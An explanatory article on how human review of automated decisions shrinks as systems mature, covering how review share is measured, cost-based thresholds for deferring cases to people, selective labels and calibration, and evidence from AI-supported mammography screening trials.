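# How human review shrinks as automated decision systems mature

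## What counts as human review and how its share is measured

When organisations start using software to approve loans, stop suspicious payments, take down posts or sort medical scans, staff usually check much of what it does, then check less as the organisation comes to rely on it. Human review means that a person examines an individual case and can change its outcome, before or after the decision takes effect. A fully automated decision takes effect without any person examining the case. Companies, regulators and researchers use these terms differently, so the measured decline of human review in a given industry depends a good deal on the definition used.

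### One case, from input to audit

In an invented but ordinary case, a traveller claims £300 from an insurer for a lost suitcase. A model uses the claim form, the receipts and the customer's history to produce a score, the estimated chance that the claim is improper. The insurer has chosen a routing threshold, the score above which the system sends a case to a person instead of deciding it alone. It chose this threshold mostly by weighing the cost of a wrong decision against the cost of a reviewer's time. If the score is below the threshold, the system pays at once. If it is above, the claim joins the review queue, the list of cases waiting for a person, and a claims handler pays or refuses it. Above a second, higher threshold, the system refuses the claim on its own. A traveller who is refused can appeal. Months later, the claim may be included in a sampling audit, in which people estimate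 the system's error rate by checking a random sample of the decisions it made alone.

| Stage | Where a person may look | Human review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A clerk types in the form | No, the clerk does not weigh the outcome |
| Score and threshold | An analyst builds the model and picks the threshold | No, the analyst never sees this claim |
| Automatic outcome | Nobody looks | No |
| Review queue | A handler reads the file before the decision | Yes, if the handler can change the outcome |
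| Appeal | A second handler reads it after a complaint | Yes, after the decision |
| Sampling audit | An auditor reads a random few files | Only if the auditor can reverse the decision in that file |

Before a handler opens a claim, software has already selected which claims look suspect and which of those to send to a person. Clyde (2021) made the same point about content moderation in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. The handler has no influence over the claims the software doesn't send.

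Data protection regulators define human review more narrowly than the table does. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), under which human involvement is meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Designing the system does not count, and neither do ad hoc spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked. An insurer with a busy appeals desk and a weekly audit could therefore have a good deal of human review in the broad sense and still, by the ICO's test, be making solely automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise concentrates on the stage when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. The narrow test suits a regulator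 deciding which safeguards apply, but the broad one is better for tracing change over time, because the narrow test stops counting a review that moves from the queue to the appeals desk.

### A share of what?

The review share is the number of cases a person examined divided by all cases in a stated group. Most confusion about it comes from the choice of group.

Suppose the insurer receives a million claims a year. The system pays 920,000 and refuses 20,000 without human review. It sends the other 60,000 to the queue, where handlers examine every one and refuse 20,000. Human review then covers 6% of all claims, 75% of flagged claims (the 80,000 that scored above the routing threshold), and 50% of adverse decisions (the 40,000 refusals). All three figures are correct, so an insurer that wanted to sound careful could publish only the 75%.

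The same thing happens in TikTok's figures. The Associated Press of Pakistan reports in *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan* that TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, and that automation accounted for 178,014,154 of them. About 6 million removals were outside the automated count, which is 3.3% of removals, or roughly one in 6,000 uploads. Neither figure is quite the share that humans review, because both omit videos that moderators looked at and left up.

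The share of cases people review is also a poor measure of how much work they do. If a system handles one million cases and people review 25% of them, they do 250,000 reviews. If volume grows to five million and the share drops to 10%, they do 500,000, twice as many. Meanwhile, the number of cases no person examines rises from 750,000 to 4.5 million. If the system errs in 1% of those, unexamined errors rise from 7,500 to 45,000, even if the company has hired more reviewers.

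The number of human moderators is a poor guide to how much a platform automates. In an early enforcement report, YouTube (2018) said that machines had first flagged 6.7 million of the about 8 million videos it removed, and that machine learning meant more people were reviewing content. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) found no correlation between the number of human moderators and the use of automation across eight large platforms. TikTok relied heavily on automated detection but also reported the most moderators, 5,827. The comparison is rough because the platforms count their moderators by different methods.

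### Found by a machine, decided by a machine

Some of the most prominent figures that platforms publish on automation concern detection. Meta's *Proactive rate* is the number of pieces of content that the company found and acted on before a user reported them, divided by all the content it acted on. The rate doesn't show who made the decision, because it counts a post that software found and a moderator removed the same as a post that software removed by itself.

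YouTube sorts its removals by "source of first detection", which doesn't measure how many of the removed videos a person reviewed. In one quarter, automated flagging came first for 9,126,392 of 9,456,987 removed videos, about 96.5%, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. People may have reviewed far more than the remaining 3.5%, because Google's *Featured policies* describes human reviewers checking content after automated systems flag it. In spring 2020, with fewer reviewers available during the pandemic, YouTube chose to let its systems remove more videos without human review. Yet the share first detected by automated flagging was nearly the same in that period, at about 95%, or 10.85 million of 11.4 million removals, as Screen Rant reported.

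TikTok publishes both kinds of figure, which makes the gap between them visible. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175,302,085 videos, 152,580,933 of them by automation, with a proactive rate of 99.1%, according to IT-Online. One quarter later the proactive rate was 99.3%. The automated share of removals, meanwhile, had gone from 87% to 97%, and the removals outside it had dropped from 22.7 million to 6 million. Anyone following only the proactive rate would have seen almost nothing happen. (Two quarters are not a trend, and TikTok's automated count covers videos "detected and removed" with automated technology, a looser description than "no person examined it".)

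The EU has online platforms report automated detection and automated decisions separately. Its Digital Services Act requires them to explain each restriction they place on a user's content in a statement of reasons, and to send these statements to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the database's format, in which platforms mark "automated detection" as yes or no and "automated decision" as fully, partially or not automated. If a user reports a post and software deletes it, the platform marks detection as "no" and the decision as "fully automated". When software finds a post and a moderator deletes it, the platform can mark detection as "yes" and the decision as "not automated".

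According to the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements in a recent 180-day window, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The other 57% cannot be treated as the share that people reviewed, because the label "partially automated" does not show whether a person examined the case. The denominator also includes only restrictions, so it leaves out posts that a platform checked and left alone.

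### Three kinds of decline

Fewer cases may reach a person, either because the insurer raises its routing threshold or because more claims score below it. Review share measures this drop directly, as long as the denominator stays the same.

Review can also move from before the decision to after it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system raises credit limits in real time, where nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome. If the insurer's software took over all 40,000 refusals and one customer in twenty appealed, handlers would examine 2,000 refusals instead of 20,000. Those cases would come from customers who had the time and confidence to complain, and would not necessarily be the ones the system got wrong. Company figures sometimes reflect this shift in their wording. TikTok's EU report for the second half of 2025 put the share of violating content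 that automated systems acted on "without prior human review" at 93.8%, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, in *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Because the figure covers only "prior" review, it doesn't show how much a person looked at afterwards. The law can also shift towards review after the decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the UK's 2025 reform as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge.

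The decline of human review is hardest to see when review becomes nominal, meaning that a person signs off without examining the case enough to change the outcome. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), gives the example of someone who must check decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, which requires reading 21 pages a minute. The recorded review share is still 100%. EU guidelines that the AEPD quotes treat such a process as solely automated if the person routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. Poland's employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. Its advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes excessive workloads, limited training and, in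 some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides.

The usual statistic for spotting nominal review is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the person changes the system's decision. It is not enough on its own because it does not account for the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers look at 1,000 cases and correctly change 10, the override rate is 1% whether the system made 10 errors and they caught all of them or it made 50 and they caught a fifth. Measuring the catch rate, the share of the system's errors among the reviewed cases that a reviewer notices and corrects, requires knowing the right answers independently. Experimenters who plant errors have those answers, but organisations rarely have them for everyday cases.

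### What a fair trend needs

Showing that human review has declined requires measuring the same thing in the same population more than once. The available figures often fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

The review share can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the review rules don't. If handlers examine half of large claims and 2% of small ones, and small claims grow from half of the total to nine tenths, the share drops from 26% to under 7%. Meta warns that a spam attack that puts the same malicious link in ten million posts can temporarily raise its proactive rate with no change in the technology. TikTok's EU removal figures for the second half of 2025 included comments for the first time, which also changed the mix. In the EU database as a whole, a few marketplaces file most of the statements, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a private compilation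 of the Commission's data, so a change in how marketplaces delist products could hide any change in how platforms moderate speech.

Definitions also change. The Commission revised the database's categories on 1 July 2025, for example by folding "scope of platform service" into a broader category for other breaches of a platform's terms. Companies also revise figures they have already published. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that some figures changed because the company reclassified content after it regained manual review capacity. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* shows revisions to both the total and the automated share of YouTube's comment removals for early 2019. A series compiled from old press coverage may therefore not match the one the company publishes today.

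A larger difficulty is that most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can seldom check them. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared all 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025 with the same companies' transparency reports, and found inconsistencies. X marked nearly all of its statements as non-automated, although its moderation was almost instantaneous. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Excluding advertising, YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other restrictions made on its own initiative under its terms, but the database of statements held only 170,000. For advertisements, YouTube's two counts agreed closely,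 but the proportions involving automation differed widely.

Taken literally, the database would show X with a review share near 100%. The 43% on the database's front page rests on the same kind of declarations. This evidence is mostly worthless for comparing companies. A single company's figures over time are more useful, as long as its definitions don't change and readers rely on the trend more than the level.

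Finally, some automated decisions never involved human review. For example, a bank's officers might review all 10,000 of its loan applications each year. If the bank then starts making 90,000 new automatic credit-limit offers a year to existing customers, the reviewed share of its credit decisions falls from 100% to 10%, even though officers still review all 10,000 loan applications.

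## How a system decides which cases a person sees

Checking a case makes financial sense when the errors the check is likely to prevent cost more than the reviewer's time. Let p be the probability that the system's decision on a case is wrong, r the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from an uncorrected error and c the cost of a review. A review prevents a loss only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × r. The expected saving is therefore p × r × L, and review pays when

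p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the routing threshold, expressed as a probability of error.

Suppose an online shop uses software to accept or refuse card orders. A review costs $4, an uncorrected error costs $200, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. A review then saves more than it costs, on average, only if the chance of error is above 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. Reviewing an order with a 1% chance of error would save an average of $1.60, while at 10% it would save $16. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles to 5%.

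How much the queue shrinks depends on how many orders fall between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the shop gets 100,000 orders a month, and the chance of error is 1% for 80,000 of them, 3% for 12,000, 6% for 6,000 and 20% for 2,000.

| Situation | Threshold | Orders in the queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review costs $4, reviewers catch 80% | 2.5% | 20,000 |
| Reviewers catch 40% | 5% | 8,000 |
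| Review costs $8 | 5% | 8,000 |
| A better model cuts the risk to 1% for half of the riskier orders | 2.5% | 10,000 |

(A better model can also lengthen the queue, if it finds risky orders among those that used to look safe.)

When reviewers catch fewer errors, fewer orders are worth reviewing. At a 40% catch rate, reviewing the 12,000 orders with a 3% risk would cost $48,000 and save $28,800, so the shop stops reviewing them, although they contain as many errors as before. But the shop can also change the catch rate, for instance by giving reviewers more time. Raising it back to 80% would be worth $70,400 a month after paying for the extra reviews. A company that treats its current catch rate as fixed will miss this gain.

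The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. If they did so in 1% of correct cases, and each mistake cost $200, the 2.5% threshold would rise to about 3.7%.

### Approve, review or refuse

The shop can mistakenly accept a fraudulent order or refuse an honest one, and it is least sure about orders with scores in the middle. Like the insurer with its suitcase claims, it can therefore set two thresholds and have people check only the orders that score between them.

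According to *Transaction risk prevention*, by the payments company Stripe, its fraud software scores each payment from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more. It lets the others through, but merchants on some plans can send those scoring 65 to 74 to a review queue.

The theory goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Researchers call this the reject option, where "reject" means that the machine declines to decide, not that it turns the customer down. Under Chow's rule, the system declines whenever the expected loss from its best answer exceeds a fixed loss from declining. For a yes-or-no question where an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the rule as two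 thresholds on the probability of "yes", c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers "no" when that probability is below 20%, answers "yes" when it is above 80%, and declines to answer in between.

The shop's rule is the same as Chow's if its reviewers are perfect. A $4 review is 2% of a $200 error, so they would see every order with a chance of fraud between 2% and 98%. If they catch only 80% of errors, the range narrows to between 2.5% and 97.5%. The range need not be symmetrical. If refusing an honest order costs the shop only $50 in lost profit, the upper threshold drops to 90%, because a review costs more than it saves on average once the chance that the order is honest falls below 4 / (0.8 × 50), or 10%.

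Many organisations can't put a price on an error, especially when the harm isn't financial. They may instead set a maximum error rate for automatic decisions, or fix the share of cases that people review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by expected loss and send those above a cut-off to a person. An organisation that fixes its review share therefore implicitly puts a price on errors. If the shop reviews its riskiest 5% of orders and the safest of those has a 10% chance of error, it is acting as though an error costs $50.

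### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty for passing a case on, which assumes that the person receiving it is equally good at every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the person's expected error on the case, and called the method learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on an unpigmented form. Chow's rule would pass those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The two methods are equivalent when the person does equally well on every case.

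Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on partly synthetic data, with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. It improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system even when the decision-maker was biased or inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use samples of an expert's decisions to train the model together with the component that passes cases to the expert. Given enough data, their training objective leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

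Joint training has a drawback for an organisation that may later cut its reviewers. If training doesn't penalise the model for mistakes on the cases it passes on, the model can become bad at deciding them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, warn that this makes the system highly vulnerable to staffing changes, because the model may have to decide cases it was meant to leave to people. They therefore train the two parts separately.

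### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule doesn't limit how many cases qualify for review, but reviewers have limited working hours. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derived the best way to divide cases when people and models must each take a set share. Each case goes to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", a penalty for using up limited capacity. If people can take 10% of cases, they should get the 10% where their advantage over the model is largest. This holds even if people would do better on every case, so a capacity limit can lead to automating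 decisions that people would make better. If the shop's staff had time for only 8,000 reviews, they would not review the 12,000 orders with a 3% risk, although each $4 review would save $4.80.

Assigning cases to particular reviewers can recover some of the loss. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, estimated how likely each of nine analysts was to judge a given alert correctly, then used those estimates to assign alerts within each analyst's workload limit. This cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They simulated the analysts because large datasets with several people's decisions are scarce.

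Capacity also varies by the hour. Lykouris and Weng argue that with a fixed threshold, a surge of borderline posts causes long delays, while in quiet periods errors go through that reviewers had time to catch. Their algorithm sends a post to review when the expected loss from leaving it to the machine outweighs the delay that reviewing it would add. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

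*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off for a language model that can refer questions to experts. Its experiments set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and for a review at 0.25, so if waiting carried no penalty, the system would refer a question once its chance of error passed 25%. With the paper's settings for waiting and staffing, the formula raises that threshold to at least about 31% when the queue is empty, and higher as the queue fills. When the queue reaches its limit of eight, the system answers everything itself. The system can therefore refer a case on a quiet morning and answer an identical one itself on a busy afternoon, and the share of cases reviewed can fall without anyone deciding to reduce it.

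Reviewers also become less accurate as they tire. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people whose accuracy improves briefly and then declines as they handle more cases. A system that tracked their workload was more accurate than systems that treated their performance as constant, at the same level of automation. It is meant to give even hard cases to the model once the reviewer is badly fatigued. That may be the best use of a tired reviewer, but it means overwork can remove human review from the cases that seemed to need it most.

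### What nobody learns about cleared cases

Every version of the rule needs an estimate of p, which has to come from cases where someone found out the right answer. Once a system clears a group of cases automatically, nobody finds out the right answer for many of them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this problem with bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

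Different kinds of decisions leave different outcomes unknown. A lender finds out whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. A platform often can't tell whether a post it left up broke the rules unless someone looks at it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias. If only selected patients get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong for everyone else.

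When outcomes are missing for unreviewed cases, estimates that wrongly favour automation tend to go uncorrected. Suppose the shop's reviewers catch every error, so that its threshold is 2%, and the system is wrong on 4% of a certain type of order. If reviewers check 50 such orders, they have a 40% chance of finding at most one error. That would put the estimated error rate at 2% or less, and the shop would stop reviewing that type. If reviews are its only source of evidence, the estimate will not change after that. If the reviewers had found four errors instead, the estimate would have been too high, at 8%, but review would have continued and later cases would have corrected it.

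Saketos and colleagues found this failure in a version of their algorithm that relied on the plain average of past reviews. To remedy it, they used a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which favours review until enough evidence has built up. Random checks of cleared cases are another remedy. Stripe alters the reported risk score of a small subset of payments, partly to measure how often its model wrongly flags honest ones.

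Errors that reviewers miss also lower the estimated error rate. If 6% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they will record an error rate of 2.4%. At that catch rate, review is worth its cost only if more than 5% of decisions are wrong, so an analyst who takes 2.4% as the true rate will close the review queue. But review is still worth its cost at the true rate of 6%, where the errors it catches save $4.80 per case.

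Retraining a model only on the cases it accepted can entrench a bad rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. In lending terms, there are two groups of applicants who would all repay, but the model accepts only the smaller group, a tenth of the population. Every loan it makes is repaid, so retraining pushes it as far as possible towards the rule it already had. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have led to a model that accepts both groups.

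Even a sound estimate can become outdated. If fraudsters move to small orders because the shop no longer checks them, the shop's estimated error rate for those orders will still be based on data from when it did.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that among cases with a stated 3% chance of error, about 3% are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

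A model's confidence score can be much higher than its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each medical exam question 20 times, and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. At the shop's costs, a 21% chance of error would make a review worth $33.60, but a system that treated the 100% score as the chance of being right would skip the review.

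Setting the threshold from past accuracy is safer than trusting the score, but it can still fail. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, examined models that choose from a list of options and assign a probability to each. They looked for thresholds that would keep the accuracy of automatic decisions at a promised level. Thresholds based on a simple estimate of accuracy failed to do this in 147 of 190 evaluations. A statistical method called Learn then Test, which adds a safety margin, succeeded in all 190. The margin allows for chance variation in the sample, but it can't guarantee much once the cases change. On items from outside the original data, thresholds with the margin failed in two of six tests. For one model, a threshold set on English text maintained the promised 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales.

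### Losses that fall on other people

The organisation chooses the threshold, so it tends to count only the losses it bears. Stripe's terms make merchants responsible for fraudulent payments they accept, so a merchant has a strong reason to count those losses. It may also count the profit it loses when it refuses an honest customer, but it has little reason to count the customer's trouble.

The gap can be large. Suppose a lender loses $50 in profit when it wrongly refuses an applicant, who then pays $1,000 more for credit elsewhere. If a review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, the lender's threshold is 10%. If L included the applicant's loss, the threshold would be about 0.5%. Applicants whose chance of being wrongly refused falls between those thresholds get no review, although reviewing them would save more than it costs. A hospital that counted only the compensation it expected to pay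 for missed cancers would also review too few cases. Selective labels help hide such losses, because the lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Review can hurt outsiders too, because honest customers have to wait while their orders sit in the queue. Counting that delay raises c. For a pair of shoes, the wait may well matter more than a small risk of error, but for a mortgage or a cancer scan it probably won't.

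### Rare disasters

An average loss can include a rare loss much larger than the others. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost the shop $100 and the remaining one costs $100,100. The average is still $200 and the threshold still 2.5%. If the shop can tell in advance which orders could lead to the large loss, it should give them their own L, as the method of Alves and colleagues allows, and review any with more than a 0.005% chance of error. If it can't, it has to rely on the average, which it may misjudge if it has too few records. A sample of 500 past errors has a 61% chance of containing no large loss, in which case the shop would set L at $100 and the threshold at 5%.

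The formula also treats cases one at a time, but a faulty software update can produce thousands of errors in a night. If the fault also lowers the system's confidence, uncertain cases will fill the review queue, and under a rule like that of Saketos and colleagues, the system will then decide the rest without human review.

Most scores also cannot support a threshold as low as 0.005%. The model would have to tell a risk of one in 20,000 from a risk of one in 2,000, and Brom and Weigang found that calibration failed in this range, which is where an extreme cost ratio puts the threshold. A single typing error could change even a decision with a stated probability of 0.9999. When an error could be catastrophic, it is safer to send every case of that kind to a person, whatever its score.

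## Radiology: from two readers to none for some scans

In breast screening, a person has long examined every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), however low the risk. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine the same mammogram. In Germany, if either reader finds a scan suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist before the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

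Software has reduced the reading radiologists do in stages. In the last stage, autonomous triage, software reports the scans it scores as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, and sends the rest to people.

| What the software does | Radiologists who read each mammogram |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (standard double reading) | Two |
| Marks suspicious regions | Two |
| Reorders the worklist | Two |
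| Replaces one of the readers | One for most or all scans |
| Autonomous triage | None for scans scored as clearly normal, usually two for the rest |

The review share stays at 100% until the last row, because one radiologist is enough for human review. Before that point, the number of readings per scan is a better measure of the decline. (An ordinary chest X-ray usually has only one reader to begin with, so autonomous triage takes it straight from one to none.)

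### Marking, sorting and drafting

Since the early 2000s, companies such as iCAD and Hologic have sold software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, says these tools raised too many false alarms. The radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald cite a landmark study that found no gain in accuracy from such tools, despite decades of clinical use. The Radiological Society of North America quotes their editorial in *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

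Other software reorders the worklist so that the most worrying scans come first. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), in England, has introduced a tool that checks chest X-rays for up to 124 findings and helps decide which X-rays a clinician should report first. Reordering changes how long a scan waits, but a clinician still reports it.

In the United States, some newer tools draft the radiology report. HOPPR's MC CXR Narrative Model turns a chest X-ray into descriptive text that developers can build into reporting software, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Human review is as complete as before if a radiologist reads the scan and corrects the draft before signing it, but it is review in name only if the radiologist just skims the scan and signs.

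### Scans tagged as normal

Sorting scans can also change how closely radiologists look at them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of scans from 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose, scan by scan, whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged scans it scored as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed an alert, marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

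When at least one reader used the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 when neither did. They recalled about the same number of women, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. (Bunk is a co-founder of Vara.)

Those rates depend on a large statistical correction, because the scans were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their old software for the harder ones. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with Vara's software and 6.0 without it, and recalls were also higher with it. The correction held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would have made it unnecessary.

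Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or alert. Part of that gap is probably because clean scans are quicker to read, with or without a tag. The researchers could not time readers working without the software, so they could not separate this from the tag's effect.

The software tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if nobody had read those scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower, because most recalls from scans tagged normal were false alarms. Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose scans were tagged normal and found 45 cancers, or one for every 68 recalls. Among the other women, they found one cancer for about every six recalls.

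The model counts only cancers that screening found, though. Any that both the radiologists and the software missed would show up in the two- to three-year follow-up, which the researchers had not yet done.

### One reader instead of two

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious regions for the radiologists. About 90% of scans in the software group went to one reader instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance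 in breast screening*.

Radiologists did 61,248 readings for the software group and 109,692 for the control group, which was almost the same size. They still found more cancers with the software, 338 compared with 262, and recalls were only slightly higher, at 1,110 compared with 1,027.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused illness, so finding more does not prove that fewer were missed. In MASAI, in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

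Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, reports interval cancers in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The trial does not establish a reduction, because a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. The researchers designed it to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did so, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The evidence was stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The improvement held for invasive cancers, so the extra in-situ cases do not explain it. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

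MASAI removed one reader and also gave the remaining reader better information, so its results support the two changes together, not the removal alone. Other tests of replacing a reader have had mixed results. Eisemann and colleagues note that in Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD study, software and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. In an evaluation that RSNA describes, replacing the second reader cut the workload by 48.7% but lowered sensitivity by 1.5%.

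Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, adopted the software before either of the MASAI reports above came out. From November 2021, one senior radiologist instead of two read the scans with low scores (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*). At first a low score meant 5 or less out of 10, but less than six months later the programme raised the cut-off to 7. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, by the programme's head, Vejborg (2026), reports that 67.4% of scans went to a single radiologist over the first 13 months.

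Lauritzen and colleagues found that the change cut readings by a third, from two per scan to about 1.3. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. Both comparisons probably overstate the software's benefit. The median gap between screenings was 993 days for the later group and 845 days for the earlier one, so cancers in the later group had longer to grow. The earlier group's recall rate was also unusually high. The rate in the previous screening round was 2.5%, according to Vejborg's slides, almost the same as with the software.

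Vejborg's team had already simulated a version with less human review, in which software alone read the lowest-risk scans and directly recalled women with the highest scores. On 114,421 past scans, this approach caught 69.7% of cancers, against 70.8% for radiologists, with a quarter fewer false alarms. The programme still kept at least one radiologist on every scan. Radiologists found 14 cancers in 53,438 low-risk scans. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous scan, and the software had no earlier scans for comparison.

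Lund University says many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with 700,000 women at 30 UK sites that is testing whether software can replace the second reader.

### Scans that nobody reads

Software that can clear normal scans isn't necessarily good at judging suspicious ones. In another Danish simulation, software read every scan alone and matched the radiologists' sensitivity, but false alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Autonomous triage avoids much of this problem by automating only the normal results.

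OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which tested letting software class some breast scans as normal without a radiologist. The trial included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, and each woman's scan was assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read every scan without software, so no woman depended on the software alone. Separately, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and classed scores of 1 to 7 as normal, while two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

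The software strategy left 19,917 scans (63.6%) unread. It cut readings by the same proportion, from 62,602 to 22,768, and found 228 cancers compared with 198. But it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, had decided in advance to accept a relative rise of up to 5%, but the actual rise was 14.8%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reported that the recall rate met the trial's standard, but on these figures it did not.

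The results differed by type of scan. On ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds up an image of the breast in layers.

Extra recalls use up some of the time saved. Vejborg estimates that one follow-up examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. Córdoba's higher recall rate means about 220 more women are recalled, which by that estimate adds the work of 6,600 to 11,000 readings. Including this work reduces the saving from 64% to between 46% and 53%.

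The two strategies together found 252 cancers. The software strategy missed 24 of them, 11 in scans the software had cleared and 13 in scans that went to radiologists. Standard reading missed 54. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, compares 11 missed cancers with 54, leaving out the 13 in scans that went to radiologists.

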